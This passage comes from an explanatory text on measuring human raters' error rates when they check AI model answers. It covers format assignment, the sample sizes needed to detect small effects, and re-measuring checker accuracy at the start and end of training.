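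Because h and f depend on the task, the raters and the model, a developer has to measure them using answers already known to be right or wrong. The simplest way is to randomly assign each rater to one format, though two-stage rating is an alternative. Small effects require large samples. For example, each format needs about 1,400 judgments of wrong answers for a 3.8-point change in f to be twice its standard error, and more if each rater contributes many judgments. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. This makes sense for human raters too, since a format that widened the gap at the start may no longer do so by the end.
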